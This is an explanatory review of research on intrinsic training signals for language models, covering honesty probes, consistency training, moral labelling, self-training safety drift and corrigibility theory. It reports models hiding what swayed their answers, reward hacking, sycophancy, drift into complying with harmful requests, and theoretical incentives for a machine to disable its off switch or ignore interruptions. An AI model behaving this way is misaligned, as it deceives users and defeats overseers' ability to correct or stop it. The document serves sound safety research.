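Canavan and colleagues suspected that benchmarks had overstated how well label-free methods work. In the usual datasets, no feature is more salient than truth, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, and tested prompting methods and probes on Llama 3.1 models. The methods included CCS, bootstrapping from the model's own labels, and a probe that uses the direction in which the activations vary most. They also tried easy-to-hard methods, training a probe on a simple labelled task in the hope that it would work on harder ones.

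In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. When the researchers added the remark "a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the researchers instead added stray exclamation and question marks to one solution, and less than two when they put one solution into the past or future tense. This suggests that the methods fail on irrelevant features only when those features are salient to the model, and who agrees with whom is highly salient to language models.

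Another dataset contained statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed the political labels, as they should. But when it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except ensembles of one kind of probe still matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Similarly, on online comments, most methods tracked whether a comment was toxic even when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit.

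Some of the failure on political statements may come from missing information. A model with eight billion parameters, answering in one word, may lack the facts to judge whether a senator quoted the right budget figure, and can then rely only on its estimate of the senator's politics. Whatever the cause, a developer would see confident labels for "factually correct" that mostly reflect which side the speaker is on.

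Unbalanced training sets caused a different problem. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true, so when CCS subtracts out the effect of the word "Yes", it should remove truth as well. As expected, CCS did much worse after training on correct solutions only. The same reasoning applies to training on incorrect solutions only, but there CCS did as well as usual or better, and Canavan and colleagues don't explain why. In a test closer to real oversight, most methods were poor at recognising harmful computer commands when the training set held few or no examples of them. Developers should expect this situation, because serious misbehaviour is usually rare in their data.

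The last test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no agreed answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. An ideal method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and all the political claims in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, which would approach 100% for the ideal method and be 50% for one that scored both kinds of claim the same way. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. The mixing itself was partly responsible in at least one case, because CCS separated the examples by dataset.

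This may be the most worrying result for honesty. Someone asked about a contested political claim can honestly say that people disagree, or that she hasn't made up her mind. A model trained on these labels would learn to assert political positions as confidently as it states arithmetic.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways of making the methods more robust. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that truth would be among the features the probes found even if it wasn't the most salient. The label-free version added probes to the ensemble one at a time and reversed the vote of any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half of the examples. Second, they added labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of two numbers. They either trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and the correct labels for the easy ones at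 once, or used the easy task to weight the probes in an ensemble. These variants sometimes did better than the original methods, but none did so reliably.

Adding easy labels brings in outside information, so this method is no longer purely intrinsic. The labels can show which of a probe's two outputs means "true", and they can penalise a probe that tracks political leaning, since politics doesn't predict which of two numbers is larger. But they can't rule out the human simulator, which tracks what people believe, because people know which number is larger and so their beliefs match the truth in every easy example.

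Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed. A developer would use these methods because no answer key exists, for instance to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method would return a full set of labels whether or not it worked, so the developer might not learn that it had failed until after a disaster. The experiments may understate the danger because they did not include models that try to hide what they know. But they also left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might have done better.

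### A small judge and GPT-5's lies

The most encouraging result comes from Qiu and colleagues, who tested whether a very weak model could detect lies from a much stronger one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 sets of about five problems on closely related topics from HARDMath, a collection of difficult applied mathematics questions. GPT-5 answered some sets honestly, and for others they told it to write solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and almost certainly couldn't follow the mathematics.

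The researchers first scored each set by adding up the log-probabilities that the judge gave to the individual solutions. By this measure the deceptive solutions did better than the honest ones. They then calculated how much more probable the solutions became when the judge read them together:

gain = log P(all solutions together) − sum of log P(each solution alone)

This score is a form of pointwise mutual information, and the honest solutions did better on it. Some invented numbers show how the two scores can disagree.

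| | Scored separately | Scored together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | −200 | −170 | 30 |
| Deceptive solutions | −180 | −168 | 12 |

Qiu and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a deceptive solution must not only look plausible, which is easy for a single text, but also avoid true statements that would expose the error. Related solutions are likely to contain such statements, so a deceptive solution fits with them less well than an honest one would. To pass, a liar would have to make all its answers support each other, including answers to questions it might not have expected.

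Their further claim that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful seems too strong. The human simulator is plausible across every question its audience could ask. A liar could also apply one false rule everywhere, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that a single false rule can be as easy to predict as the truth. GPT-5 had no reason to do this, because nobody had told it how the researchers would score its solutions. Qiu and colleagues caution that they tested only lies written on request, and that the signal might miss deception that arises naturally or that training has adapted to evade it.

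It is also unclear whether the judge detected dishonesty or error, because the deceptive solutions were both insincere and wrong. Telling the two apart would require including honest mistakes, and perhaps misleading solutions that reach the right answer. The "direct" score was also a rather weak baseline, because it measured how probable the text was, and the judge was never asked to assess whether the solution was correct.

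Success at detection also doesn't mean that training for coherence would make a model honest. Such training would raise the joint score of the answers, not the gain. In the invented example, the lies have a higher joint score than the honest answers (−168 against −170) because each lie is so plausible on its own.

### Giving everyone the same answer

Developers can train a model to give the same answer whoever is asking, instead of searching for its beliefs. Models are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. If a model answers correctly when the user hints at no opinion, but incorrectly when the user seems to want the wrong answer, the first answer is probably closer to what the model believes.

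In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each clean question with a wrapped version in which the user says they like a particular wrong answer. They trained the model either to give the wrapped question the same response it had given the clean one, or to have the same activations when reading the wrapped question as when reading the clean one. The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer.

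| | Before | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two Gemma models also did slightly better on ordinary knowledge questions, and Gemini did slightly worse. Training Gemini instead on clean answers from an older model, GPT-3.5, cut its accuracy on those questions from 90% to 66% and made it more sycophantic. This fits the idea that the method works by elicitation, since a model's own clean answers contain what it already knows and another model's may not.

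Of the signals so far, this one comes closest to capturing honesty as distinct from truth. The clean answer is the training target even if it is wrong, so a model that believes the chewing-gum myth will learn to repeat it both to doctors and to people who believe it.

People still decide which changes of wording should make no difference to a model's answer. The answer a user hopes for shouldn't affect how the model does a sum, but a user's allergy should affect what it suggests for dinner. Even an opinion can be evidence, such as when a user who has just walked past a shop says it is shut. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people have to supply the clean questions, the ways of wrapping them, and filters that keep only the questions on which the model already behaves well. They warn that without such filters, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

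### When the clean answer is already sycophantic

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the starting model behaves badly. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The sycophantic models had learned from conversations in which the user always proposed a correct answer to a mathematics problem and the model confirmed it. These models tended to confirm wrong answers as well.

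Consistency training usually made sycophancy worse. Of 174 runs in which the model generated its own training labels, only 25% reduced it. Matching activations, which had worked well for Irpan and colleagues, reduced sycophancy in only two of 20 runs and raised it by 19 percentage points on average. Yet in all 20 runs, the same method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

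Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens brittle behaviour. The reward-hacking models used many different tricks, whereas the sycophantic ones stuck to a template of validation and praise. This would also explain why the results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who started from ordinary models whose clean answers were mostly free of sycophancy. In Africa and Mani's study, the clean answers often contained it already.

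Sycophancy hardly changed when the models trained on their own most likely answers, with no scoring or selection. It increased when a separate reward model selected the answers, so the risk isn't limited to intrinsic signals. Ordinary post-training seems to protect against it. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in versions already trained to follow instructions. Developers who want to use a model's plain answers as a standard of honesty therefore need to check those answers first, using something other than consistency.

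### Hiding what changed the answer

A model can also be dishonest about its reasons. If a user's hint sways a model and its written reasoning mentions the hint, a reader can discount the answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that consistency training can stop a model from mentioning the hint while the hint still influences it. The model is trained to reproduce the response it gives to the same question without the hint. That response never refers to a hint, so the training discourages the model from mentioning one, whether or not it still affects the answer.

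The comparison covered only questions where adding a hint had switched the answer to the one it suggested. After training to match whole responses, two models mentioned the hint in far fewer of these cases, including with kinds of hint that had not appeared in training. They did become less likely to follow the hints they had trained on.

Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model follows the hint. If p is the rate on hinted questions and q the rate on clean ones, each response to a hinted question earns

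reward = −(p − q)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. With p at 40% and q at 5%, following the hint earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on anything else in the response, so the model is free to mention the hint.

With kinds of hint that the models had not seen in training, this method reduced hint-following at least as well as matching whole responses did, and the models mentioned hints about as often as before or more often. However, one of the two models became less open about the kind of hint it had trained on. The method allows models to mention hints but doesn't reward them for it. Imran and colleagues note that developers could add such a reward, but a model might then learn to mention every hint it sees, including those that had no effect on its answer.

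## What intrinsic signals reveal about harmlessness

An honest model can still do harm, because accurate instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than wrong ones. To be reliably harmless, a model has to know what people call harmful and also be disposed to avoid it. A model may mark the claim "it is fine to read a partner's private messages" as false, then help a user break into their partner's phone. Experiments in which a model labels moral claims measure only its knowledge, so to measure its disposition, researchers have to see what it does when someone asks for something harmful.

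### Recovering common moral opinion

Alizadeh and colleagues tested four base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on their knowledge of everyday moral judgements. They used internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for mutually predictable labels, to mark 2,024 claims as true or false. The claims came from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. One claim was that it is polite to quit a job with no notice.

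The ICM labels matched the crowdworkers' judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance, and the chat version scored about eight points higher. The base model therefore contained much more information about common moral opinion than its direct answers showed. Some of the gap may come from the format of the task, since Shrivastava and colleagues found on other datasets that a few examples with random labels can bring out much of the same information.

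Results on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios sorted by moral theory, were less even. ICM raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, which includes cases like feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. It helped less with utilitarian comparisons, where the model must pick the more pleasant of two experiences, such as playing hide and seek with a little brother who giggles throughout or with one who then naps without whining. Accuracy there rose only from 52% to 60%. Using a larger model helped more than ICM did, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 76% on these comparisons without ICM and 82% with it.

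This weakness matters for harmlessness because deciding whether to answer a risky question means weighing the size and likelihood of a harm against the benefit of answering, whereas most people can say at once that expired meat is bad for a dog. The utilitarian comparisons come closest to testing this kind of weighing, but they involve pleasant afternoons rather than serious harms.

The labels also limit what these scores can show. Norm Bank is meant to record what participants thought, not to set a standard of right and wrong. The ETHICS labels come from English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes scenarios on which they disagreed too much. High accuracy therefore shows that ICM can recover common opinion where one exists. If most people accepted a harmful practice, a model that recognised the harm would be marked wrong. Developers may also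 need guidance most on the excluded scenarios.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model failed whenever it denied someone a right. The average failure rate was 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM.

The lower failure rate could reflect a large reduction in bias or just a stronger habit of answering "true", because every statement affirms a right and the expected answer is always "true". Labelling every statement "true" would produce no failures, and those labels would be extremely easy to predict. ICM is prone to this kind of labelling when its consistency rule doesn't prevent it. Adding statements that deny people their rights would help to distinguish less bias from a habit of answering "true".

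The wording of the statements is also a problem, because a model that denies that women "have" the right to equal pay may be describing the law in some countries, not endorsing it. All the models did better when the statements said that people "should have" a right instead.

### Whose opinion counts

People disagree about what is harmful. Some think a joke about a prophet is harmless fun, and others think it is a serious wrong. A single set of labels for "harmless" must reflect either one side's view or an average.

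ICM can produce a separate set of labels for each group that someone names. Pei's George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), tested this on American survey questions. ICM predicted how a group, such as Republicans, would answer some of the questions, and a chat model used these predictions as examples when predicting the group's other answers. The chat model was right 81.93% of the time, compared with 81.03% when the examples were the group's real answers.

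*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) extended the work to surveys from thirteen countries. Accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's examples and 71.2% with real answers. Naming one of thirteen countries takes less than four bits, so nearly everything else the model needed was already in its prior or in the questions. Coherence also mattered separately from accuracy, since replacing ICM's examples with equally accurate but less coherent ones made predictions on both surveys about eight points worse.

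ICM failed for some groups, though this is not visible in the averages. Compared with giving the model no examples, it brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues then added a little human input for the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. In each of four runs, they found the question on which the model was least certain, fixed its label to the real survey answer, and repeated the search.

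Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points to 70%. Fixing the answer to a randomly chosen question instead gave only 42%. The coherence score fell as accuracy rose, so the most coherent labels the search had found for these countries were not the most accurate.

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the training text contains too little about some populations, or describes them misleadingly. This is plausible for Nigeria but harder to believe for Britain, whose people write a lot of English text. The search may instead have settled on a poor set of labels, and one correct answer was enough to move it to a better set. These runs used a single random seed, so part of the gain may also be luck.

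Even if a perfect version of this method showed that most Republicans accept something that most Democrats consider harmful, a developer would still have to decide which view should govern the model's reply to a user whose politics it doesn't know. The labels also record only the most common answer in each group, so a Nigerian who disagrees with most other Nigerians is no better represented than before.

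### Voting on harmful requests

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured models' disposition to give harmful responses. They trained five small chat models on competition mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests, using majority vote, which rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. The requests came from three collections designed to get past safety training. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of new requests from the same collection that drew a harmful response.

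In twelve of the fifteen combinations of model and collection, the model gave a harmful response to fewer than half of the requests before training. Attack success fell in eleven of these and stayed at 1% in the other. Khattar and colleagues conclude that voting strengthens whichever response already dominates. Consistent with this, attack success rose from 82% to 94% in one of the three combinations where harmful responses dominated at first.

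The other two cases don't fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-0.5B's attack success rate on the same collection fell from 74% to 0%, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 90% to 88%.

Khattar and colleagues offer a reason for the strength of refusals that also helps explain the 74% case. The training procedure uses the end of each response as its answer, because that is where the solution to a mathematics problem usually appears. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 47 of 64 responses and refuses in 17. If all 17 refusals end in the same words and no more than five harmful responses share an ending, the refusals win the vote because theirs is the most common ending, even though the model usually complied.

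Voting might be better described as strengthening the kind of response with the most uniform wording. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response is harmful, so if a model ended every harmful response with "Hope this helps!", the same procedure could make the model more harmful.

The mixed training also made the models worse at mathematics. Without harmful requests in the mix, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 22% to 31.5% on the competition problems. With them, it finished at 18% to 22%, depending on the collection, even though the researchers had added training steps so that the models would see as much mathematics as in the unmixed runs. Some models fell back on stock phrases here too. Llama-3.2-1B often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", whatever the problem was. After training with one collection, Llama-3-8B solved none of the mathematics problems but still complied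 with 88% of the harmful requests.

Attack success rose in all five models even when the researchers added 50 ordinary instructions to the mathematics problems instead of harmful requests. It rose from 4% to 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 27% to 38% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but by only two or three points for two other models. Training on mathematics alone had made little difference in nearly every case. Khattar and colleagues think that rewarding models for following instructions made them more likely to follow harmful ones.

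A developer might try to prevent this by giving no reward unless the winning answer is a number. In one test with ordinary harmful requests, this filter prevented both the change in refusals and the decline in mathematical performance. It failed against prompts designed to exploit the training.

Attack success rates don't show whether a model's knowledge changed. Llama-3.2-3B probably recognised harmful requests about as well after training on ordinary instructions as before, but nobody tested this by having it label them. The Claude assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels did well on safety, but that result is also evidence about disposition rather than knowledge, and it came from a judge that had learned from human judgements.

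### Safety drift during self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that train on tasks they set themselves, including Absolute Zero, whose reward comes from running code. That reward is an external check, so the results are not direct evidence about intrinsic signals. But like confidence and agreement, the reward doesn't depend on whether a response is harmful.

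Every self-trained model tested became less safe. A 200-step repeat of Absolute Zero's training, with the model tested every ten steps, showed a gradual decline in safety. No explicitly harmful content was found in the training data the model had generated. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

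The Absolute Zero models started as base models, so they lost whatever caution they had picked up from text rather than the results of safety training. Another system in the study, a computer-use agent, was safer to begin with. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and clicked on the websites.

The clearest evidence that a model's disposition can change while its knowledge stays the same comes from an experiment that involved no training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, write notes on strategies that had worked in earlier programming tasks. Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and its success rate at producing harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The network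 was the same in both cases, so the drop in refusals can't be due to lost knowledge of what harmful code is. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a more extreme change in models trained on their own refusals. In self-distillation, a model answers a question with extra text in its prompt, then learns to give the same answer without that text. The updated model repeats the process. The training target comes from the model's own probabilities, although a person chooses the extra text.

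The researchers used 20 harmful questions, all of which the models refused at first, and a single word of extra text, "Excellent". On a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, compliance then rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Compliance did not rise like this when the extra text was "Do not help with my request". Larger Qwen3 models changed more than smaller ones.

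These figures probably overstate what a developer would normally see, because the researchers reported each model at the training stage where it was most harmful on a separate sample of questions. But performance on mathematics and instruction-following remained intact, so the models had not simply broken down.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra word slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words in a reply, and that repeated training amplifies the change. The original and final models did differ most in those first few words. If a reply opens with "I'm sorry", a refusal usually follows, so a small shift at the start can change the rest of the reply. Their hypothesis would explain how a model could lose its tendency to refuse while keeping most of what it knows.

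### Letting people write the principles

If a signal that ignores harm cannot be trusted to preserve harmlessness, people could make it account for harm by writing down what they want. Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with a human-written constitution. ICM would use coherence to apply the constitution to thousands of cases, labeling which of two replies follows each principle better. Developers would then train an assistant on these labels, in the same way as the Claude assistant.

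In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division of labour, except that the model judged its own replies instead of searching for coherent labels. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a short list of subjects and possible dangers, and a document based partly on Claude's constitution. The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. It also wrote criteria for a good reply to each dilemma, then graded its own replies against the criteria and the document.

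Training on the best replies lowered the model's score for carrying out harmful tasks from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. Its score on matching harmless tasks stayed at about 77, so the training did not make it less likely to carry out tasks in general. The training used only single questions and answers, but the test required tool use over several steps. This is good evidence that a model can use written principles to change its own disposition without anyone labelling its replies.

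The outcome still depended heavily on what people wrote. With a document that covered only safety, the score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. A document that covered only helpfulness did little to reduce harmful behaviour, and one that listed the principles without explaining them worked less well than the full document. General principles alone were also not enough. When the reward measured only whether a reply followed the document, without the criteria for each dilemma, the harmful-task score rose to 26.7.

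Zhang and colleagues warn that the method amplifies the model's own interpretation of the document and could reinforce flawed or narrow values in it. Better coherence would not remove this danger, because bad values can be coherent too.

People would therefore have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and whose view to follow when groups disagree. They would also have to check how the model interprets their principles. Under a principle against helping anyone make a dangerous gas, one model might refuse Anthropic's example question about household chemicals, while another might answer it to warn people of the danger. Each model could apply its interpretation perfectly consistently, and only the people who wrote the principle could say which interpretation they meant.

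The Nigerian survey results suggest asking people about the cases on which the model is least certain. But a model can misapply a principle with high confidence, so people would also need to check some labels at random. If the model misapplied a principle in 2% of cases, checking 150 random labels would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. They would then have to test the trained model on real requests, because a model could label every case correctly and still not follow the principles in its responses.

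## What intrinsic signals reveal about deference

When checks or live tests reveal a mistake, people need to be able to correct the model or stop it. That depends on the model's deference, which involves different facts from honesty and harmlessness. What counts as a lie or a dangerous gas changes slowly, so a model can learn it from old text, but to defer to someone it needs current information about who is in charge and what that person wants.

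Suppose a hospital's scheduling assistant finished training in March, and in June a new head of surgery tells it to stop moving operations to weekends. Measuring the model's confidence or coherence in March could not have revealed this instruction, because nobody had given it yet. This follows from the information argument, which also explains why searching for coherent labels could not reveal one reader's private taste in poems.

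The assistant can read the instruction in June, so training only has to give it a disposition to follow such instructions, even when they interrupt work that seems to be going well. An intrinsic signal might strengthen that disposition, weaken it or have no effect on it.

### What corrigibility requires

Researchers call a demanding form of deference corrigibility. According to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a corrigible system does at least four things:

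- It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to fail this test. A machine that maximises some quantity U will usually achieve more U if it keeps running and keeps U as its goal. This is true even if it knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because switching would mean less U.

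Rewarding the machine for shutting down removes its incentive to interfere with the shutdown button only if the reward exactly equals what it expects from carrying on with its work. If it expects 10 points from carrying on, a shutdown reward of 4 gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

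Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal job. They found no design that met all these requirements. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, since a machine with a reason to deceive would look for ways to deceive that the penalty didn't cover.

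### Why a machine might keep its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which deference is worthwhile. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. Its objective is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

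Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. If the human is rational and knows U, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The robot therefore gets U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average is never smaller than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore always at least as good as the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

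For example, suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will let the robot act if U is +10 and switch it off if U is −20.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in this example is worth 6 − 14e, which beats switching off unless she is wrong more than 43% of the time. A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it puts the probability of +10 at 95%, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

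Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the better alternative. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain or the human is well informed, and less if it has a strong prior opinion. Not waiting can be reasonable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

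*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar result when the human first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates U from them. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only when it is uncertain about what she wants.

### What changes when the reward is intrinsic

Suppose U is instead a reward that the model can compute for itself, such as its confidence in an answer, and the model computes that acting will earn a reward of 3. The human still decides on her own grounds, and there is a 30% chance that she will switch the model off.

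| | Reward is the human's own value, unknown to the robot | Reward is intrinsic and known to be 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 3 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 6 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |

Her decision no longer gives any information about the reward, so waiting for it cannot raise the expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the same situation by treating the human as a chance event, like lightning. If she allows the action with probability p, waiting is worth pU, which is never more than the larger of U and 0.

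Making the model uncertain about an intrinsic reward would not solve the problem. If the reward averages 3 and her decision is unrelated to it, waiting is still worth 2.1. Her decisions might track the model's confidence, for example if she tends to stop it when it hesitates. But the model can calculate its own confidence, so it would not need to consult her.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward. In its setting, an agent receives no reward after shutdown, which is permanent, but it can rewire its reward to give itself more than twice the highest ordinary reward. A model trained on an intrinsic reward may not need to do this rewiring, since padding an answer with predictable text can raise some of these rewards.

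### Trained models may not maximise their reward

All of this assumes a machine that chooses actions to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such machines. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but its training has not taught it to care about the button.

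The objection applies well to the experiments on confidence and agreement. A model that trains on majority votes over mathematics problems never encounters an off switch, so training cannot directly reinforce disabling one. The figure of 2.1 therefore poorly predicts how that model would behave. But it does show that the reward does not support deference, so any deference in the trained model must come from elsewhere, such as pretraining or earlier safety training.

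Turner limits the argument to one family of training methods, and had not yet analysed models that start from language pretraining when writing the essay. Turner also allows that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because all the tasks have reward in common.

Training could also discourage deference without making reward the model's goal. Suppose an agent works on long tasks and earns reward when it judges that it has finished. When a user interrupts, the agent earns nothing if it stops, but full reward if it ignores the interruption and finishes. Training would then reinforce ignoring interruptions just as it reinforces picking up rubbish. Developers could avoid this by leaving interrupted runs out of the training data, but only if they noticed the problem.

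A footnote to the essay includes Quintin Pope's view that an AI that doesn't care about reward would probably still want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Soares and colleagues worried about this incentive, which applies whatever the model's values are and however it acquired them.

### Deference as a concept learned from text

A model might instead have learned the concept of deference from human writing, which describes sailors obeying captains and surgeons stopping when the anaesthetist tells them to. An intrinsic signal could then elicit deference like any other learned concept. Developers could write the task sentence "Response A is more willing to accept correction from authorised people than Response B" and let ICM label thousands of pairs. The model would learn a general rule about stopping when an authorised person says so, and the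 prompt could specify who is currently authorised.

This seems a good reply to the information argument, because the general rule doesn't change when a hospital appoints a new head of surgery. But the same writing contains justified mutinies, brave whistleblowers and many fictional robots that fight their own shutdown. People tend to admire those who disobey a bad order and turn out to be right.

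Developers want something less common, a model that stops even when it is fairly sure the order is a mistake. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 cases, the deferential reply is also the best one on other grounds. In the other ten, an operator halts useful, harmless work. The rules "do what is best" and "accept correction" fit the 990 cases equally well and give different answers only in the other ten. Coherence would favour whichever rule comes more naturally to the model. People could decide between the rules by labelling a few of those ten cases, but the labels would be outside information.

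As with harmlessness, even if the labels are correct, the model might recognise the deferential reply every time and still keep working when someone tells it to stop.

### Limits of uncertainty about people's wishes

The off-switch game suggests building deference on the machine's uncertainty about what people want. This foundation has weaknesses of its own, which Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, demonstrates with a programming error. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the human fully knows.)

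In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only she knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the machine assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. A faulty machine will take the risky action whatever she tells it, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1.

In half of the faulty cases, or 5% overall, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average outcome. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, she would be better off without the machine. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine treats it as evidence about which value is correct and still calculates a higher expected payoff from continuing.

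The outcome improves if the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction. The human can always ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty machine will avoid the states where the switch works if it can find a way around them. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine would also need no incentive to remove the module.

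A sign error is the same kind of mistake as choosing the wrong polarity, and some intrinsic signals cannot rule out that mistake. If developers used such a signal to estimate what people want, they would especially need Carey's module.

Another difficulty, the problem of fully updated deference, can arise without a programming error. If the human in the earlier example makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 4.6 for the robot. It would get 6 if it could disable the switch, learn U by watching her and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility, because the robot's only source of information is her decision about the switch.

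Once a machine has learned everything it can about people's wishes, it has no reason to consult them, and its final estimate plays the same role as the known reward of 3. If the estimate is right, the loss of deference may do little harm. But if the machine's initial assumptions excluded the truth, it will pursue a mistaken goal with confidence, and people will have lost the means to stop it. Preventing it from learning about people doesn't help, because then it would learn nothing from their decision to switch it off.

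*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent responds properly to shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. Real operators often stop a machine as a precaution, and they may do so because of something the machine has not observed.

*Corrigibility Transformation* constructs a corrigible version of nearly any goal, using predictions of how much reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. Developers could in principle apply this to an intrinsic reward, but the deference would then come from the construction and from the people who designate the channels for corrections, not from the intrinsic signal.

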